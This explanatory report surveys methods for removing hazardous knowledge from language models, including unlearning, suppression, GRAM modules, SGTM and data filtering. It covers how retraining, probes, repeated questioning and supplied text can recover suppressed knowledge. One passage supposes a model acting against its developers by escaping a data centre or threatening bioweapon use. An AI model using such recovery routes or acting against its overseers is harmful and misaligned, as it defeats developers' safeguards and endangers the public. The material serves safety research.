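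A probe is a demanding test because it can detect a fact even when the model won't or can't state it. But the model may not use a fact that a probe can read, and a probe may fail only because the information has changed form. If a model is trained to defeat one type of probe, another type could still read the fact. PARS's results against retraining are therefore more persuasive than its results against probes would be.

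*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* restricts the unlearning update to what is specific to the target fact. Suppressing a concept that many facts share, such as that of a capital city, lowers the score on the target fact, but a little retraining on other facts can bring back the concept, and the target with it. CIR therefore identifies the directions common to many texts, in both the model's internal states and the training gradients, and removes them from the calculation of the update.

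The paper reports that this unlearned WMDP facts robustly without disrupting general performance. If the explanation is right, the method that damages neighbouring facts least would also be the hardest to reverse. Developers, who otherwise seem to face a choice between precision and durability, could then have both. But when Baser and colleagues made edits harder to get around, the edits also changed more of the neighbouring knowledge.

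### Suppression when users cannot reach the weights

For a company that keeps a model on its own servers, suppression may be useful even if every fact remains in the weights. Users cannot inspect neurons or restore old weights, and the company decides whether they can retrain the model. It can also filter requests and notice when one account keeps rewording the same request. Suppression makes an ordinary user who asks a dangerous question once much less likely to get an answer, and a determined user has to make more attempts, each of which the company may notice.

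The danger may also be smaller than the recovery results suggest. As Infobae points out, Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Choosing the right answer from four options is easier than writing instructions that work, and a model whose processing fills with noise when the subject comes up may be unable to write them. Such a model would be of little use to someone without access to its weights, even though it still contained the knowledge.

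Suppression alone is a weak barrier. Gupta and colleagues recovered answers just by asking questions, and the best of their four methods lowered the leakage rate by only about a sixth. A company that relies on suppression therefore also depends on its filters and monitoring, and it loses both if someone steals the weights or if it releases them.

The developer's own later training could also undo the suppression. Developers often keep training a model after unlearning, to improve its coding or adapt it for a customer. In the experiments described above, further training on an unrelated subject raised WMDP scores for most methods, so a test done before such training is weak evidence about the finished model. The developer would have to repeat the test after every later round of training, and preferably make unlearning the last step.

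*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* raises a different objection, that a model might itself act against its developers even if no user ever gets past the safeguards. Such a model would be less able to break out of a data centre if it had no knowledge of most software vulnerabilities, or to threaten people with a biological weapon if it had no knowledge of biology. Keeping users away from the weights does not reduce this risk, because the model uses those weights every time it runs. If suppression leaves the knowledge intact in the middle layers, the developer would need evidence that the model cannot use it there, and a low score on question-answering tests does not provide any.

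## Training models so that harmful knowledge can be detached

Editing, pruning and unlearning all start with a model in which hazardous knowledge is already mixed with everything else. A developer who controls the original training can instead decide in advance which weights will learn the hazardous material, then delete those weights before release. This avoids having to search a trained model for the knowledge, which Bayazit and colleagues did with their masks.

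The most developed method of this kind is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio created with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested it on models with up to 5 billion parameters.

### How GRAM works

1. Before training, the developer adds extra neurons to the MLP in every layer. The neurons form groups called modules, one for each hazardous subject. The ordinary MLP, called the core, is much larger than any module.
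2. On general text, the core learns in the usual way. Some of the time a random module is also active, so that the model's general ability does not depend on which modules are present.
3. On text about a hazardous subject, such as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. The other modules are off.
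4. Before release, the developer deletes the modules for any subject that users should not have.

If *E*₁ is the core and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules, the output of a layer is

$$h_{out} = E_1(h_{in}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{in})$$

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during step 3, but in the main experiments they were also updated on 30% or 50% of the hazardous batches. Updating them on a higher share makes the model better at the hazardous subject while the module is on, but the model also retains more of that knowledge after the module is removed.

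### Comparison with filtered models

The natural standard for GRAM is a model that never saw the hazardous text. Roland and colleagues trained such models and compared them by compute ratio. If *s*(ℓ) is the training step at which an ordinary model reached the loss ℓ on some kind of text, then

$$CR = \frac{s(\ell_{model})}{s(\ell_{ordinary})}$$

The denominator is the ordinary model's total number of training steps. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means that a model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

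The first test used 2 million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. On topics whose module stayed on, GRAM averaged 0.95 and the filtered models 0.96. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, GRAM scored 0.61 on those stories, while a filtered model trained without them scored 0.65. Both scores are presumably this high because most of what helps a model predict one children's story also helps with the others.

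In a second, more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, whereas GRAM needed one. The modules also worked in combination, so the researchers count 16 possible versions from that single run.

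Roland and colleagues then retrained each version on about half a million tokens from the removed subjects. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, lost most of its effect, which fits other evidence that later unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. They say this test represents a limited attacker, since half a million tokens is little more than 1% of the original training data on each subject, and that with enough data even a filtered model would partly recover the knowledge.

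A simpler method trains a model without the hazardous text, then adds a small set of LoRA weights for each subject. It matched GRAM in most tests, but its performance fell when several sets were active together.

Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between the ordinary model and one without its virology module widened as the models grew. This is encouraging, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. The gap also only compares models of the same size. With the module removed, larger models still predicted virology text better than smaller ones.

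### Why mislabelled text does less damage

Both filtering and GRAM need labels that say which text is hazardous, and nobody can label a whole training set without mistakes. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model trains on it as usual. GRAM's forerunner, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), was designed to handle such errors better. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a few of a model's existing neurons and attention heads for the hazardous subject and treat text in three ways.

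| Text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Predict and learn | Predict but do not learn |
| Labelled harmless | Off | Predict and learn |
| Unlabelled | Predict and learn | Predict and learn |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

A simplified example shows why this tolerates missing labels. Suppose a reserved weight *r* and an ordinary weight *g* both push a model towards "blue" as the colour of orvite, and the model has learned the fact when *r* + *g* = 1. Both weights start at zero. Out of every five texts about orvite, four are labelled and update only *r*, while the fifth is unlabelled and updates both weights equally. The reserved weight gets five updates for each one that *g* gets, so training ends with *r* = 5/6 and *g* = 1/6. Deleting *r* leaves a sixth of the association. A filter would have removed the four labelled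 texts, but with enough repetition the fifth would still have trained *g* to 1.

Real training seems to favour the reserved weights even more. Once they have begun to specialise, hazardous text updates them more strongly even when nothing blocks the other weights from learning, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. By that measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the remaining weights. With a filter, the figure is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew, though the largest had just 64 million parameters.

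GRAM has the same advantage. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the training data, the compute ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. However, a real classifier is more likely to miss hazardous documents that look unlike the ones it catches, and a module may be worse at absorbing those. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

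Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. A weak filter left out articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also left out those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance, so a higher figure means a greater loss. The last column shows how much biology text it took to restore the knowledge to its normal level.

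| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | Other subjects | Retraining to recover biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. It had a 5% loss on everything else, whereas the filtered models gained because the computing saved by filtering was spent on more general text. RMU's suppression lasted for only 13 million tokens of retraining. SGTM's suppression may have lasted longer partly because the model was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two recovered biology knowledge at much the same rate in the later stages of retraining.

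The full SGTM model, with its reserved weights still in place, was also poor at biology. Its loss was 85% on the same scale, because so few weights could learn the subject. Such a model would be of little use to a vetted biologist. Letting some shared weights learn from biology text improved the full model and still allowed strong removal of biology knowledge. GRAM's occasional updates to the core involve the same compromise.

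### Leaving the material out

If users will never need the hazardous knowledge, a developer can filter it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this with biology related to weapons, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, their weak filter sent such documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

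The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored at chance level when they had to complete an answer rather than choose a letter. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times more than the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is not much computing for a serious attacker, but they expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP questions and texts alone cost over $200,000 to make.

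A model can also use information from its prompt that it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard that scrambles the model's internal states on the subject prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both retraining and supplied text. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, and GRAM probably does too. An assistant that can search the web may therefore be able to look up and use the knowledge its developer removed.

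Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text, since a hazardous sentence may appear in an otherwise ordinary article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using a small classifier to mark medical tokens. They then either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

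Using placeholders worked better. The largest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering out whole documents instead gave a fraction of about 1/30. The placeholder model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little knowledge of biology and kept its other abilities. These fractions can't be compared with GRAM's compute ratios, because Rathi and Radford compared training runs of different sizes, while GRAM's ratio refers to steps within one run. Rathi and Radford's ordinary models also probably read far more about the target subject than GRAM's did.

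Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after placeholder filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Filtering's durability advantage over unlearning therefore depends on the filter's precision. Even a small rise in labelling errors also made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate for these errors by removing anything remotely suspicious and training a larger model on what remains, though this somewhat reduces the model's general ability.

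### Filtering a trillion-parameter model

The largest example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model has roughly 3 trillion parameters and scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. It failed twice as often as that version but still outperformed its predecessor.

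The result provides little evidence about filtering from the start, because the cuts came in two later phases, mid-training and reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model uses the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the training that followed, so whatever the base had learned about hacking was presumably still there. Moonshot also deliberately kept the model's general coding skills, which help with finding flaws in code.

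### What detachable storage adds, and what it costs

The main advantage over filtering is that the developer can keep the knowledge for people who need it. A biosecurity laboratory could use a model with its virology module while the public used one without it. Editing allows this only if the developer also keeps the original weights, which means storing two full models.

Another advantage of modules over edits is that they cover whole subjects. The developer needs labelled text rather than a list of triples, so a module can also include procedures and skills that triples represent badly. Removing a module doesn't necessarily remove every route to a harmful fact, because some supporting facts will appear in general text and be stored in the core, so multi-hop leakage remains possible.

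Modules also suit models that people can download. If the developer deletes the modules before release, users never receive those weights, whereas an edited or unlearned model often still contains knowledge that no longer appears in its output. But the complete model becomes a more valuable target for theft.

The extra computing is modest. SGTM reduces training efficiency by about 5–6%, and GRAM uses at most 10% more active weights in the MLPs. Planning ahead is a larger burden, because a developer must choose the subjects and label the text before an expensive training run, and can't use the method on a model that already exists. If a new danger emerges a month after training, the developer must again choose between an edit, unlearning and refusal. Modules are also too coarse for removing a single fact from an otherwise harmless subject.

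GRAM is still a research method, and Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model. Roland and colleagues warn that it would complicate a production system. They also don't know how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect a GRAM model; it could blur the separation between the core and the modules. Like Shilov and colleagues, they measured how well models predict text, not whether someone could use them to do harm.

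### Hazardous ability that rests on general knowledge

A module can hold only what is specific to its subject. Attacking a computer network and running one both require knowing how networks work, so text about networks in general belongs in the core, where it supports both. The phishing example showed the same problem with facts rather than skills. If the developer moves the shared knowledge into the module, deleting the module harms ordinary users, but keeping that knowledge in the core also keeps some of the hazardous ability. Roland and colleagues accept that where the overlap is large, no method may be able to separate hazardous knowledge cleanly from ordinary knowledge.

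In the experiments, the knowledge targeted for removal overlapped with knowledge worth keeping. The Wikipedia model lost a good deal of medicine and chemistry when SGTM removed biology, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability along with its coding skills. Virology may be easier to separate than cybersecurity, since it depends more on particular facts that a model can't work out from general principles.

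Better reasoning could make it easier for models to reconstruct deleted knowledge. A reader of the LessWrong announcement by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Such a model would still need time and computing power to reconstruct what was in a deleted module, and reasoning alone could not recover some facts that come only from laboratory work. How long the delay would last is unknown, because the models in these experiments were far too small to attempt the reconstruction.
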